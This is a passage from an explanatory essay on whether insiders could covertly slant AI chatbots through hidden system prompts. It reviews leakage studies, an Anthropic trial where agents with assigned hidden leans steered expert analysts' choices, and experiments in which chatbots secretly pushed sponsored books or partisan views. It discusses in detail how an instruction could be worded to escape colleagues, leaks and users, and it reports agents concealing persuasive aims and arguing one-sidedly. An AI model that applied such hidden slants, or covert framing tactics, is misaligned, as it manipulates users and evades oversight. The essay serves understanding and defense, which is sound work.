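Srivastav and colleagues cite a less famous example, a 2023 report of mental health support applications whose operators had prompted them to promote drug sales without telling users that this was advertising. The case involves commercial promotion rather than a political edit by an insider at an AI company, but it suggests that people use hidden prompts in more ways than the famous Grok failures show.

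### Reasons to think such edits are rare

If subtle cases exist, a selection effect would explain why they are missing from the record, but it gives no reason to think they do exist. The same reasoning would apply whether insiders had made a thousand subtle edits or none, so the claim that subtle cases exist needs other evidence.

Some of that support could come from leaked prompts, published prompt histories and whistleblowers, which can expose an edit even if the model never gives a strange answer. Suppose again that ten subtle edits exist. If each has a 5% chance of discovery by any route, the probability that all ten stay hidden is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence against them. If leaks and whistleblowers raise the chance to 30%, the probability falls to about 3%, and the absence is much stronger evidence. But somebody who reads a leaked prompt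 still has to recognize a mild line as a slant, and a skilled insider would have worded it to prevent that.

The people who tamper may also lack the necessary skill or patience. According to Fortune, xAI's Babuschkin said the employee behind the February edit had "thought [it] would help", which sounds more like carelessness than a plan. Guzdial told 404 Media that it is "not actually easy" to make a model spread a specific person's ideology quickly, and that correcting even one false belief, such as that people should eat a stone a day, would be slow and technically difficult. Mowshowitz observed that when something is called a skill issue, some people assume that somebody will solve it, while others presume, usually correctly in his view, that it will persist.

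Subtle prompt edits could also be rare because patient manipulators prefer to tamper with training, as the AI Futures Project suggests. But an employee who can change only the prompt does not have that option.

A careful insider also has to avoid being caught by colleagues. Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, argues that an attacker will often want to check whether a secret loyalty has taken hold. The loyalty must then be detectable to the attacker, and defenders might find the same test. Banerjee calls this "a pretty weak claim" and is writing about loyalties instilled by training, but the argument applies fairly well to prompts too. Ruling out rare misfires would take thousands of trial answers, which would probably leave a record on the company's own systems. An employee the company identifies could be fired, prosecuted or shut out of the industry,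 and Banerjee hopes this prospect will deter rational people from trying.

An earlier post, *Secretly loyal AIs* (2025), finds it implausible that anyone could hide a plainly worded declaration of loyalty in a system prompt, since whoever wrote it could let only their allies see it. That is a good objection to a blatant order, but not to an instruction that colleagues could read without suspicion.

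Colleagues are a weaker check on an executive, who can order the tests openly and describe them as quality control. The AI Futures Project relies on the law in such cases. It expects that if a chief executive published one set of instructions and secretly used another, an employee would report it, provided the law protected and rewarded whistleblowers. It expects the company would then face at least securities fraud charges. An executive who published the slanted instruction itself, worded as guidance on balance, would not be hiding a second set of instructions.

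## Whether an instruction stays within its subject

An instruction overgeneralizes when it affects answers outside its subject, such as when an instruction about short-term rentals changes answers about tax forms or cakes. Overgeneralization is easiest to see as intrusion, when the instructed subject appears in an unrelated answer, as in Grok's replies about baseball in May 2025. People who think tampering is inherently conspicuous doubt that a careful author can prevent overgeneralization. Researchers can help settle the question by adding an instruction to a prompt and measuring its effect on answers about other subjects.

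### Why instructions spread

The system prompt can affect the probability of every token, so no mechanism turns off an instruction about rentals when the question is about cakes. The model has to give the instruction almost no weight in that case, and how well it does this depends on its training.

An author can add "when relevant" to an instruction, but the model still has to interpret those words. It may apply an instruction about rentals to a question about hotel taxes, which the author may regard as a separate subject. Naming a subject also makes the model more likely to mention it, and even an instruction to avoid a subject usually has to name it. Language models learn from text in which related words occur near each other, so "eucalyptus" becomes more probable once "koala" is in the context.

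Chatbots that store facts about their users have a similar problem. *OP-Bench* (2026) measured attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it computes the next one. After adjustment for length, models gave substantially more attention to the stored facts than to the user's question. Attention weights alone don't prove what caused an answer, and part of the fault lay with the software that selected the facts, which supplied them even when they were irrelevant. Still, the answers overused the stored facts. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes cases in which a model answered a factual question correctly, then added unrequested advice about mental health or careers based on the user's profile. Another answer needlessly mentioned the user's situation as "an intern with a tight budget".

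### Two measurements from 2024

In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) coined the term "semantic leakage" for the influence of irrelevant words in a prompt on a model's output. They wrote 109 prompts that each mentioned an irrelevant detail and left a sentence for the model to complete. GPT-4o gave eucalyptus leaves as the favorite food of a man described as liking koalas, and school bus driver as the job of a man described as liking yellow.

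Each prompt had a control version without the detail. The researchers measured how often the full prompt's answer was closer in meaning to the detail than the control's answer was, counting ties as half. A model that ignored the detail would score 50%. All 13 models scored higher, and GPT-4o scored between 70% and 85%, depending on which software measured the similarity. Human judges put one Llama 3 model's leakage rate at 67%, somewhat below the software's 71% to 77% but still well above 50%. Llama models with extra training in following instructions generally leaked more than versions without it. Gonen and colleagues suspect that this training rewards specific answers over generic ones.

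These rates don't show how often a political instruction would appear in ordinary conversations, because the researchers chose details with strong associations, and a half-finished sentence about someone's favorite food gives a model very little other information to use. Since a man's liking for koalas might be relevant to his favorite food, *Guilt by Association* (2026) also tested attaching the detail to someone else. The model was told that Henry liked koalas and had to name Michael's favorite food, and the koalas still influenced its answer.

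In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) collected 100 pieces of feedback that should apply only in some situations, such as a request to answer specific Python coding questions with code and no explanation. They wrote half themselves and had GPT-4 write the rest. They then put each piece into the prompt of Mistral-7B, a small open model, and told the model to apply the feedback only where applicable. They compared its answers with those it gave without the feedback.

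On questions where the feedback applied, the model's adherence to it rose by an average of 0.677, on a scale where 1 means much better adherence than before. On questions where it did not apply, answers still changed by an average of 0.503 along the same dimension. Some of these questions were unrelated to the feedback's subject, such as when the Haitian revolution began, and others were close to it, such as which C++ libraries are good for trees.

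The second figure counts changes in both directions, so random differences between two answers increase it. But a version of the model the researchers trained to keep such answers unchanged scored only 0.133 on the same measure, so chance explains at most about a quarter of the spread.

Stephan and colleagues also had the model reason, before answering, about whether the feedback applied. This roughly halved the spread to 0.246 but also lowered adherence to 0.402. Their own method did much better, with adherence of 0.563 and spread of 0.150. But it retrains the model on examples of where the feedback does and does not apply, which an insider who can edit only the prompt cannot do.

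### How well current models judge relevance

Mistral-7B is tiny by today's standards, so its failures may be weak evidence about the chatbots people now use. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight much newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6. The system prompt listed 16 remembered facts about the user and told the model to use them when relevant without forcing them into the answer. The researchers then made the same request in two situations, only one of which suited a particular preference.

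In one pair of situations, the user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. The user can afford it in the first situation, but in the second has only enough credit for coffee from a self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 should have set the preference aside in the second situation, but it advised the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later.

Across 1,227 such pairs, excluding those in which a model hedged between options, the models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs. They answered both appropriately in only 4% to 18%. They did much better when choosing from four prepared replies: seven of the eight models got between 54% and 66% of pairs right, and Grok 4.6 got 24%. Most of the models could often recognize that a preference did not apply, yet still followed it when they wrote the answer themselves.

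Removing the phrase "when relevant" changed the misuse rate in the multiple-choice test by at most a few percentage points. A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true without being applicable, helped more. With it, GPT-6 Astra used the preference both times in 54% of pairs, down from 71%, but the share for some other models was still as high as 85%.

In Lu and colleagues' tests, however, the preference was almost always on the same topic as the request. Their results are therefore evidence that models misapply coffee preferences to coffee questions, not that they bring up coffee in answers about tax law. Users also generally want a chatbot to respect their preferences, which may make models especially unlikely to set one aside. An insider's instruction about rentals might therefore stay out of baking answers but still affect answers about hotel licensing or zoning.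 To a reader, this overgeneralization would look like part of an on-topic answer.

Models do much better when the condition is clear-cut. *Test, then Route* (2026) studied rules structured like "refuse if the request asks for medical advice, otherwise answer". Gemma-3-4B, an open model even smaller than Mistral-7B, applied simple if-then rules correctly 98% of the time when the outcomes were labels such as "block" and "allow", and 96% of the time when they were longer words or phrases. A 2% error rate would still mean 200 errors in every 10,000 answers, and a rate of one in 10,000 could be enough for discovery on a busy public chatbot. But larger models may do better, and an error of this kind may not look odd to a user.

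Training can also improve how precisely a model applies an instruction. In *ScopeIF*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied instructions that govern one part of an answer, such as the last sentence of every paragraph. They write that current models handle rules for a whole answer well but struggle with these narrower ones. After training on about 17,000 examples, two small models matched or beat stronger ones such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. This skill differs from deciding whether a subject is relevant, but the result suggests that imprecise instruction-following comes partly from what developers have chosen to train for.

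The problem has probably shrunk for instructions that state when they apply, but it remains serious where the model must judge whether an instruction fits the situation. These studies can't show how fast the problem is shrinking because they used different models, instructions and scores. A better model also doesn't necessarily keep its instructions separate.

### Spread that a reader would miss

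An instruction can affect many answers without producing anything that a user would notice. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, put a secret word in a model's system prompt, told the model not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The word appeared in none of the stories. A second copy of the model read two stories and had to pick the one written with a given word. Llama 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded 78% to 79% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 71%, compared with 50% for guessing.

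Some of the traces were obvious. With "lighthouse" as the secret, Opus wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and in 14 of 30 trials it could name the word from the story alone. But in most trials the models could not name the word. Picking the right story is easier because the reader already knows the word and has a second story for comparison, while a chatbot user normally has neither.

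When told to avoid every theme associated with the secret word, most models overcorrected, moving so far from it that the second copy picked the wrong story more often than chance would explain. With "patience" as the word, Opus wrote about a man hurling a plate against the kitchen wall. Leakage also grew with model size in two families. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%.

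Leakage depended heavily on what the model was writing. Short jokes leaked nothing, partly because the models told the same few stock jokes whatever the word was. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 clearly leaked, at 71%, while the other four models in that test scored between 45% and 53%. A story lets the model choose the setting, characters and images, and each choice can carry a trace of the prompt, whereas an answer about a tax form involves far fewer such choices. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless found that even routine outputs carry some information about facts a model has correctly refused to reveal.

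These traces had no political content, but a 2025 study by Neumann and colleagues found political changes. They told six commercial models from 2024 that the user belonged to one of 50 groups, such as socialists, Christians or union leaders, and then asked for descriptions of all 50. They put the user's group in the system prompt in one version and in the user's message in the other.

For each group, the researchers used software to score how negative the descriptions were, then took the difference between the most and least negative across all the audiences. The average difference was larger with the system prompt in five of the six models. The gap between the two versions reached 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was almost zero for GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt said that the user was a socialist, Claude wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo", but when the user said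 so, it described centrists as people who draw ideas from both left and right.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because only the system-prompt version told the model to answer in a way that was true to the user's identity. That extra instruction may explain much of the difference. When Holtzman and West moved a secret word from the system prompt to the user's message, it leaked more in every model they tested. The safer conclusion from the 2025 study is that a short hidden line about the audience can change how a model describes dozens of groups the line doesn't mention.

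In a second experiment in that study, one line of a system prompt had both conspicuous and inconspicuous effects on the same answer. Neumann and colleagues asked the models to rank four cases by priority in each of 40 scenarios, including one about organ transplants. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered the transplant question in a caricature of Black American speech and ranked case C above case B. When the user supplied the same information, the model answered in standard English and ranked B above C. Anyone would notice the caricature, but few readers who saw only one of the rankings would know that two patients had changed places.

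An instruction could affect answers on many subjects outside its own without users reporting it, because they wouldn't notice changes as faint as the swapped ranking.

### Instructions too weak to matter

An instruction may also fail because it does too little. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) built on an earlier project in which 73 research teams used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They gave the task to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and ran each 20 times. In another 20 runs, they began the prompt by telling the agent that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces this support and who favored tougher immigration laws.

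The stated belief had almost no effect on the estimates. For both agents, the average estimated effect of immigration went from -0.008 to -0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from what the belief predicted. The 24 human teams with the most anti-immigration views reported an average of -0.013, compared with -0.001 for 24 teams with neutral views.

The human comparison is observational. Researchers with different views may also differ in training or in other ways, and the gap between the teams is small. The belief also appeared at the start of the task, not in a system prompt, alongside competing instructions to write a plan before analyzing anything and not to tune the results. Still, the agents had a great deal of freedom in choosing countries, variables and statistical models, and their estimates did not shift toward the belief.

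Alizadeh and colleagues then tried an explicit instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. The table shows how many runs ended with the conclusion that the evidence supported the hypothesis.

| What the researchers added to the task | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| A stated anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
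| An instruction to select supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The increases in the second row are small enough to be chance. Claude Code's increase in the third row is too large to be chance, yet its statistical results barely changed. The share of its estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19% to 26%, which was within the margin of error. Claude Code mainly changed how it interpreted the results. In 12 of the 20 runs, its plan set no rule for what would count as support, and in at least 10 of those it went on to find support. Someone who checked only the estimates would have seen almost nothing wrong, although a careful reader could have compared the conclusion with the tables. An explicit lean, meaning a side the model is instructed to favor, also had an effect in a trial that Anthropic ran with experts.

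A mere statement of belief can have more influence when a model has no data to analyze, as when it is asked whether a war was justified. Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Our Biases?*, gave six models 160 prompts on ten topics, from abortion to gravity. Some prompts stated the user's opinion and then asked a yes-or-no question. Others also told the model to focus on evidence for or against that opinion. The answers systematically followed the prompt's framing, even on factual topics. However, users stated these opinions as their own in their messages, so a line that an insider hides in the system prompt might not have the same effect.

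### Between too weak and too strong

An insider needs an instruction that changes answers on its subject without intruding on others, and a simple calculation shows how that could be possible. Suppose an instruction triples the odds that an answer about the rental rule stresses its cost. If 40% of answers did so before, about 67% will now. Suppose it also triples the odds that an answer about baking mentions rental rules, which one in 100,000 did before. A million baking answers would then contain about 30 such mentions instead of 10, and hardly anyone would see a pattern. To put rental rules into half of all baking answers, the instruction would have to multiply the odds by about 100,000.

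Real instructions multiply some odds by more than others. Eucalyptus is a very unlikely favorite food for a person, but a single mention of koalas was enough to make GPT-4o choose it. In the Mistral-7B experiments, stronger adherence to feedback on its own subject went with larger changes to answers on other subjects, although the link was much weaker for the method that Stephan and colleagues designed to limit such spread. An insider who strengthens a mild instruction because it does nothing may therefore make it more intrusive as well as more effective.

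That trade-off does not always hold. Researchers have produced prompts that make a model misbehave only on chosen questions and answer the rest normally. Newer models are also better at following clear conditions than at judging relevance, so the risk that an instruction will affect unrelated answers depends partly on how precisely its author can define the subject.

A usable range therefore probably exists for some instructions, and it is likely to be widest for a modest slant on a contested subject. Such a slant does not need forceful wording, and if it spreads, it will probably affect related subjects, where readers are less likely to find it strange. The range also depends on the model. The instruction that reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts left nearly all of Codex's unchanged, so an insider would have to test wording on the target model even if it had worked on another.

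## Whether experts notice a lean set by a hidden prompt

Professionals who work on questions with several defensible answers should have the best chance of noticing a modest slant, because they know the other answers exist. In a randomized trial published by Anthropic in October 2026, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 professional analysts an AI agent with a hidden system prompt that told it which side to favor on several technical decisions.

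Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) is a study of deference rather than tampering. It examines the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. The researchers needed agents with known preferences, so they created them as an insider would, by writing the preferences into text that users could not see.

### Five decisions and five coin flips

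The analysts specialized in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions. All had passed a test on it, and 65% had either a postgraduate degree or at least six years of experience, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Their client was Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of its members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board had to decide whether to extend it to every farm or close it. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, but it had not defined productivity.

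Each analyst worked on the cooperative's data with Claude Code for about an hour, then submitted an estimate of the service's effect and a recommendation. The analysis required four decisions, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. For each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor, and a fifth flip determined whether it would favor extending the service or closing it.

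One of the decisions was whether to measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose that farms using the service grow 5% more per hectare but spend 3% more on seed, fertilizer and labor. Their yield per hectare clears the board's threshold, but their yield per unit of cost rises by only about 2% (1.05 ÷ 1.03 ≈ 1.02) and falls short. The coin decided which measure the analyst would hear a case for. An agent that favored yield per hectare could truthfully say that land is hard to come by, while one that favored yield per unit of cost could truthfully say that a bigger harvest is little use to a farmer who spent the gain on fertilizer.

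The system prompt told the agent to present its lean as its own opinion and to make the best case the data allowed. It prohibited lying, inventing data and hiding unfavorable results, and let the agent change its position if the evidence clearly contradicted it.

### How often the analysts followed the lean

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts' choices matched the coin flip 86% of the time. If the agent had had no influence, they would have matched about half the time.

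Herdagdelen and colleagues also express the effect of the lean as *a* − *b*, where *a* is the share of analysts who chose option A when the agent favored A, and *b* is the share who chose A when the agent favored B. Averaged over the four decisions, this difference was 72 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 60 to 83. If the two groups are equal in size, the share of analysts who follow the lean is ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2, so 86% and 72 points are equivalent. If nobody chose an option just to defy the agent, the coin flip determined about 72% of the decisions. In the other 28%, the analyst would have chosen the same option either way, and half of those choices matched the coin by chance.

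The table gives the rates for each decision as 新智元 reports them. The last column applies the formula above, so it is approximate.

| Decision | The two options | Followed the lean | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% | 84 points |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally, or bigger producers count for more | 90% | 80 points |
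| Method of comparison | Compare how enrolled and other farms changed over time, or compare their levels and adjust for other differences | 82% | 64 points |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms only, or the whole membership | 81% | 62 points |

Many analysts may have had no opinion for the agent to overcome. But in 38 of the 200 decisions, the analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. When the agent disagreed, the analyst switched sides 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. Each percentage is based on only about 20 cases if the coin split them evenly, but the gap is far too large to be due to chance.

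On X, Tamkin described one such analyst, who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan, then gave the plan to Claude Code. The agent wrote the code and argued for changing two of the plan's decisions, as its coin flips required, and the analyst accepted the changes in a one-line reply.

### Steering a conclusion through its ingredients

The lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. When the agent favored extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favored closing it. Some analysts chose a compromise, a one-year trial. The estimated effect was 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, meaning that a difference at least that large would occur about 7% of the time if the lean did nothing. By the usual 5% standard, the experiment did not establish an effect, but with about 25 analysts in each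 group, it could easily have missed a moderate one.

Herdagdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and again not significant (p = 0.110). They attribute the weak results to the little room for judgment that remained by then. An analyst with an estimate of 6% and a board that wanted 3% to 4% more or less knew what to recommend.

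But the agent had already influenced the estimate. Each of the four earlier choices could move it by several percentage points, enough to push it across the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those four decisions alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Because coin flips set the leans, the analysts' own backgrounds can't easily explain this link. The 82% is less certain than the 86% because it comes from at most 50 recommendations and was not one of the estimates the researchers had preregistered.

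This would be useful to an insider. An agent that openly pressed for closing the service might make an analyst wary, and in this trial such pressure did not reliably work anyway. Advice about whether to weight farms by size sounds routine. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, worries about this kind of analysis, in which the code and arithmetic are correct but the result depends on choices the analyst barely considered. The German site KIberblick, in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), adds that a reviewer looking for mistakes won't catch the problem, since neither option is a mistake.

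### What the analysts knew

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to look back at their conversations with the agent. 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed every lean were about as confident in their conclusions as those who had resisted at least once, with average scores of 71 and 73 out of 100.

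The 15% figure doesn't show that the other analysts had forgotten the agent's part or were hiding it. Someone asked why they measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason, and won't necessarily add where they first heard it. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately. Nearly half also declined to call the recommendation more their own, which suggests that many of them knew the agent had contributed a lot.

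The figures show that an analyst's own account is a poor record of the agent's influence. Turner likewise concludes that people's reports of how much they relied on AI are unreliable. A manager who read only the written justifications would have found sensible reasons and, in most cases, no sign that an agent had supplied them.

None of this settles whether the analysts noticed the lean. In one sense they could see it, because the agent told them which option it preferred and why. But they could not see that it would have argued the other side just as earnestly if the coin had landed differently. KIberblick reports that nobody suspected this. Herdagdelen and colleagues say only, in their abstract, that participants "did not know the agent was assigned a lean". An analyst might have wondered about the agent's motives without knowing about the assignment, so KIberblick's claim is stronger and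 deserves a little more caution.

Even if the trial's result is exactly right, 50 people are too few to show that suspicion would be rare at the scale of a public chatbot. If 6% of analysts would become suspicious in this situation, a group of 50 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045), so the trial rules out only rates above roughly 6%. Among a million users, 6% would be 60,000 people, and a few of them might investigate and publish what they found.

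Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called the result classic subliminal manipulation. That seems too strong, because the analysts read the agent's arguments in full and could have disputed any of them. The hidden part was how the arguments were selected. This is closer to what a lawyer or a salesperson does, except that people know whom a lawyer works for.

### Why an honest argument was enough

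On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst never took a position or asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. Herdagdelen and colleagues attribute the agent's influence to this one-sidedness, since it had not deceived anyone about the data.

KIberblick compares the pattern to anchoring, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974. People start from the first figure or proposal they see and adjust it instead of looking for their own answer. Professional experience offers limited protection. In an experiment that The Transmitter recounts, researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the prices swayed them as much as they swayed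 undergraduates. The students admitted being influenced, while the agents largely denied it and credited their professional judgment.

The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) that experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect in the Anthropic trial either. A sample of 50 is small for comparing subgroups, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit from experience. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) gives some reason to expect such a benefit. In that study, 20 professionals thought aloud while completing a data-science hiring test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the problem into parts and scrutinized the agent's output, but finished less of the test.

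That habit is a good defense against bad code. It probably helps less against a lean toward one of two valid methods, because an expert who checks the agent's argument for yield per hectare will find it sound. To notice the lean, the expert would have to ask what the agent left out.

The analysts also had decent reasons to go along. Only 3 of the 50 made a serious error in method or code, compared with 6 of the 11 who worked without AI. The 50 were also faster, with a median time of 65 minutes rather than 90. Those 11 had chosen to work without the agent, so the groups may have differed from the start. Still, an analyst who finds an assistant fast and competent loses little by taking its advice when choosing between two acceptable options. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. An insider who wanted a particular report would get it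 either way, but changing people's minds would require persuasion.

### How far the result carries

In the trial, a hidden prompt strongly influenced users without their knowledge, which refutes the claim that prompt manipulation must be conspicuous to the person using the system. The trial also shows that a crude manipulation can go unnoticed. The instruction stated outright which side the agent should take, and a colleague who read it would have understood it at once, but users saw only a helpful assistant with an opinion.

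It doesn't test whether such an instruction stays within its subject. Each agent worked on a single task, so no one asked it about unrelated subjects, such as baseball or cakes, where the instruction could have intruded. An insider who edited the prompt of a general chatbot would still face that risk.

Several features of the trial made deference likely. It used one task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to agriculture, whereas an agricultural economist might have had a firm view on how to measure a farm's productivity. Just under a third of the participants had at most two years of experience as analysts. Nobody had given them a reason to distrust the agent, while many Grok users had read about its prompt in the news by the summer of 2025.

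The timing of the registration is a smaller problem. Researchers register an analysis plan in advance so that they can't pick whichever analysis turns out best. These researchers registered theirs after 17 participants had begun, which weakens that protection somewhat. The delay could matter for a borderline result such as the 17-point effect, but it can hardly explain an effect of 72 points.

The largest gap is between farm statistics and politics. The participants had no stake in how to weight the farms, and they had probably formed most of their stated preferences only minutes earlier. Someone with settled views on abortion or immigration already knows the opposing arguments and often expects to be lied to, so we can infer very little about that person from the 60% switching rate. The agent also didn't try to move anyone to a plainly worse option. However, *The AI steered them wrong and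 they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a separate experiment in which ordinary users did shift toward inferior options.

Experts' technical choices can have political consequences, though. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) cites a reanalysis of the immigration project that Alizadeh and colleagues built on. The reanalysis found that researchers' views affected their results through eight choices, such as which countries and survey years to include. An agent that argued for one side of each choice might steer a study of immigration much as Claude Code steered the report on Greenfields, but nobody has shown this yet. When researchers only told coding agents to hold an anti-immigration belief, the choices the agents altered were not the ones that set anti-immigration researchers apart, and their overall results barely changed. The Greenfields agents had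 a specific side to argue on each decision, which may be why their leans were so much more effective.

A lean can also come from the model itself. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. An analyst who receives confident advice to measure yield per hectare therefore can't tell whether it reflects an insider's instruction or the model's ordinary habit. Comparing notes with another analyst might not help. In the trial, two analysts who did so would often have found their agents arguing opposite sides, because separate coin flips set each agent's leans. An insider would more likely give every user the same lean, so the analysts' agreement would look like independent confirmation. IT之家 reports the researchers' warning that such a "false consensus" could arise even without tampering if many teams use one model with the same defaults.

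They suggest that agents present the strongest case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Both would probably reduce accidental deference, but whoever controls the system prompt can switch them off. Measures that the user controls are harder to disable. KIberblick recommends writing down one's own inclination before consulting the agent, then asking it for the best argument on the other side. Writing things down was not enough for the analyst with the 40-minute plan. Asking for the opposing case might have worked better in this trial because the agent was instructed to be honest, but an insider could omit that instruction.

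## Whether ordinary users notice slanted answers

In the Anthropic trial, the agent told the analysts which option it preferred. A chatbot that recommends a novel or explains a political issue may not reveal that it has a preference, and the person using it often knows little about the subject. Several research teams have given members of the public a model with a hidden slant. Most measured whether people noticed the slant and, separately, whether their opinions or choices changed.

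Rates of noticing are hard to compare. Asking people whether a chatbot was biased can make them suspicious, while counting only those who mention bias unprompted misses people who noticed but said nothing. Some people also report bias in neutral models. If 22% report bias in slanted answers and 10% in neutral ones, the slant accounts for only about 12 percentage points.

### Steering shoppers toward a product

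In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who often read e-books to each choose a book from a catalog of 5,495. Some used a conventional search page, while others talked to a shopping agent that ran on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing without influence would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

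For three of the groups, the agent had instructions to persuade people to take a sponsored book. One of these groups received a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels. In another, the agent also had instructions to hide what it was doing. Afterward, participants said whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favored. The detection score in the table is the share of the books each participant named that were sponsored, averaged over all participants. People who perceived no bias count as zero.

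| What the shopper used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat agent listing sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat agent told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat agent told to persuade, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat agent told to persuade and to conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

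Listing sponsored books first barely changed the share of people who chose one, but telling the agent to promote them more than doubled it. Only 22.3% of the people whose agent was told to promote the books reported any bias. Most of those who did had noticed real bias, since 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

When the agent concealed its aim, 14.6% of participants reported bias. This probably overstates how many noticed, because, judging from Salvi and colleagues' figures, roughly 10% also reported bias when the agent described every book neutrally. Compared with that baseline, concealed persuasion raised reports of bias by about 5 points and unconcealed persuasion by about 13. Sponsored choices rose by 14 and 34 points respectively. Concealment therefore cut both the influence and the extra reports of bias by about 60%, so an insider who kept the aim secret would have had a much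 weaker effect.

The agents rarely made false claims. They praised the sponsored books, but the best predictor of a reader's choice was how they treated the other books, which often got a caveat or a short, flat description. This is a correlation, since the agents chose their own tactics as each conversation developed. It is still a good example of framing bias, and the reader had no fuller description of the neglected books for comparison.

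The readers also mostly kept the books they chose. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, people in the persuaded groups kept their books about as often as everyone else. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points in each of those groups.

People can also notice a product without realizing why it was mentioned. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that picked a product related to the conversation and instructed GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o to work it into the answer. They had 179 people use either this chatbot or a version without ads. The advertising was heavy, averaging nearly eight mentions per conversation. In the four groups with ads, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. One participant thought the chatbot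 had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were "popular and trustable sources", and some people mistook advertising links for references.

People objected more readily when an ad did not fit the task. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and got a sentence about making classroom materials with Canva, a design service. The participant later listed the response as problematic. The ad was a commercial version of the intrusions that exposed Grok.

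Tang and colleagues measured influence mainly through participants' ratings and comments, which are weaker evidence than actual choices. Participants rated GPT-4o's answers with unlabeled ads as more credible and helpful than its answers without ads, but each group had only about 30 people.

### Partisan chatbots and slanted autocomplete

Political slant might be easier to spot, since people expect it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues had 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans talk to a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover funds among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They proposed a budget, then revised it after getting the chatbot's feedback.

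Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised that of veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal one cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. The chatbots also shifted opinions in a second task on obscure topics such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. But on topics that liberals usually support, the liberal chatbot moved people no further than the neutral one, apparently because the neutral one also moved people that way.

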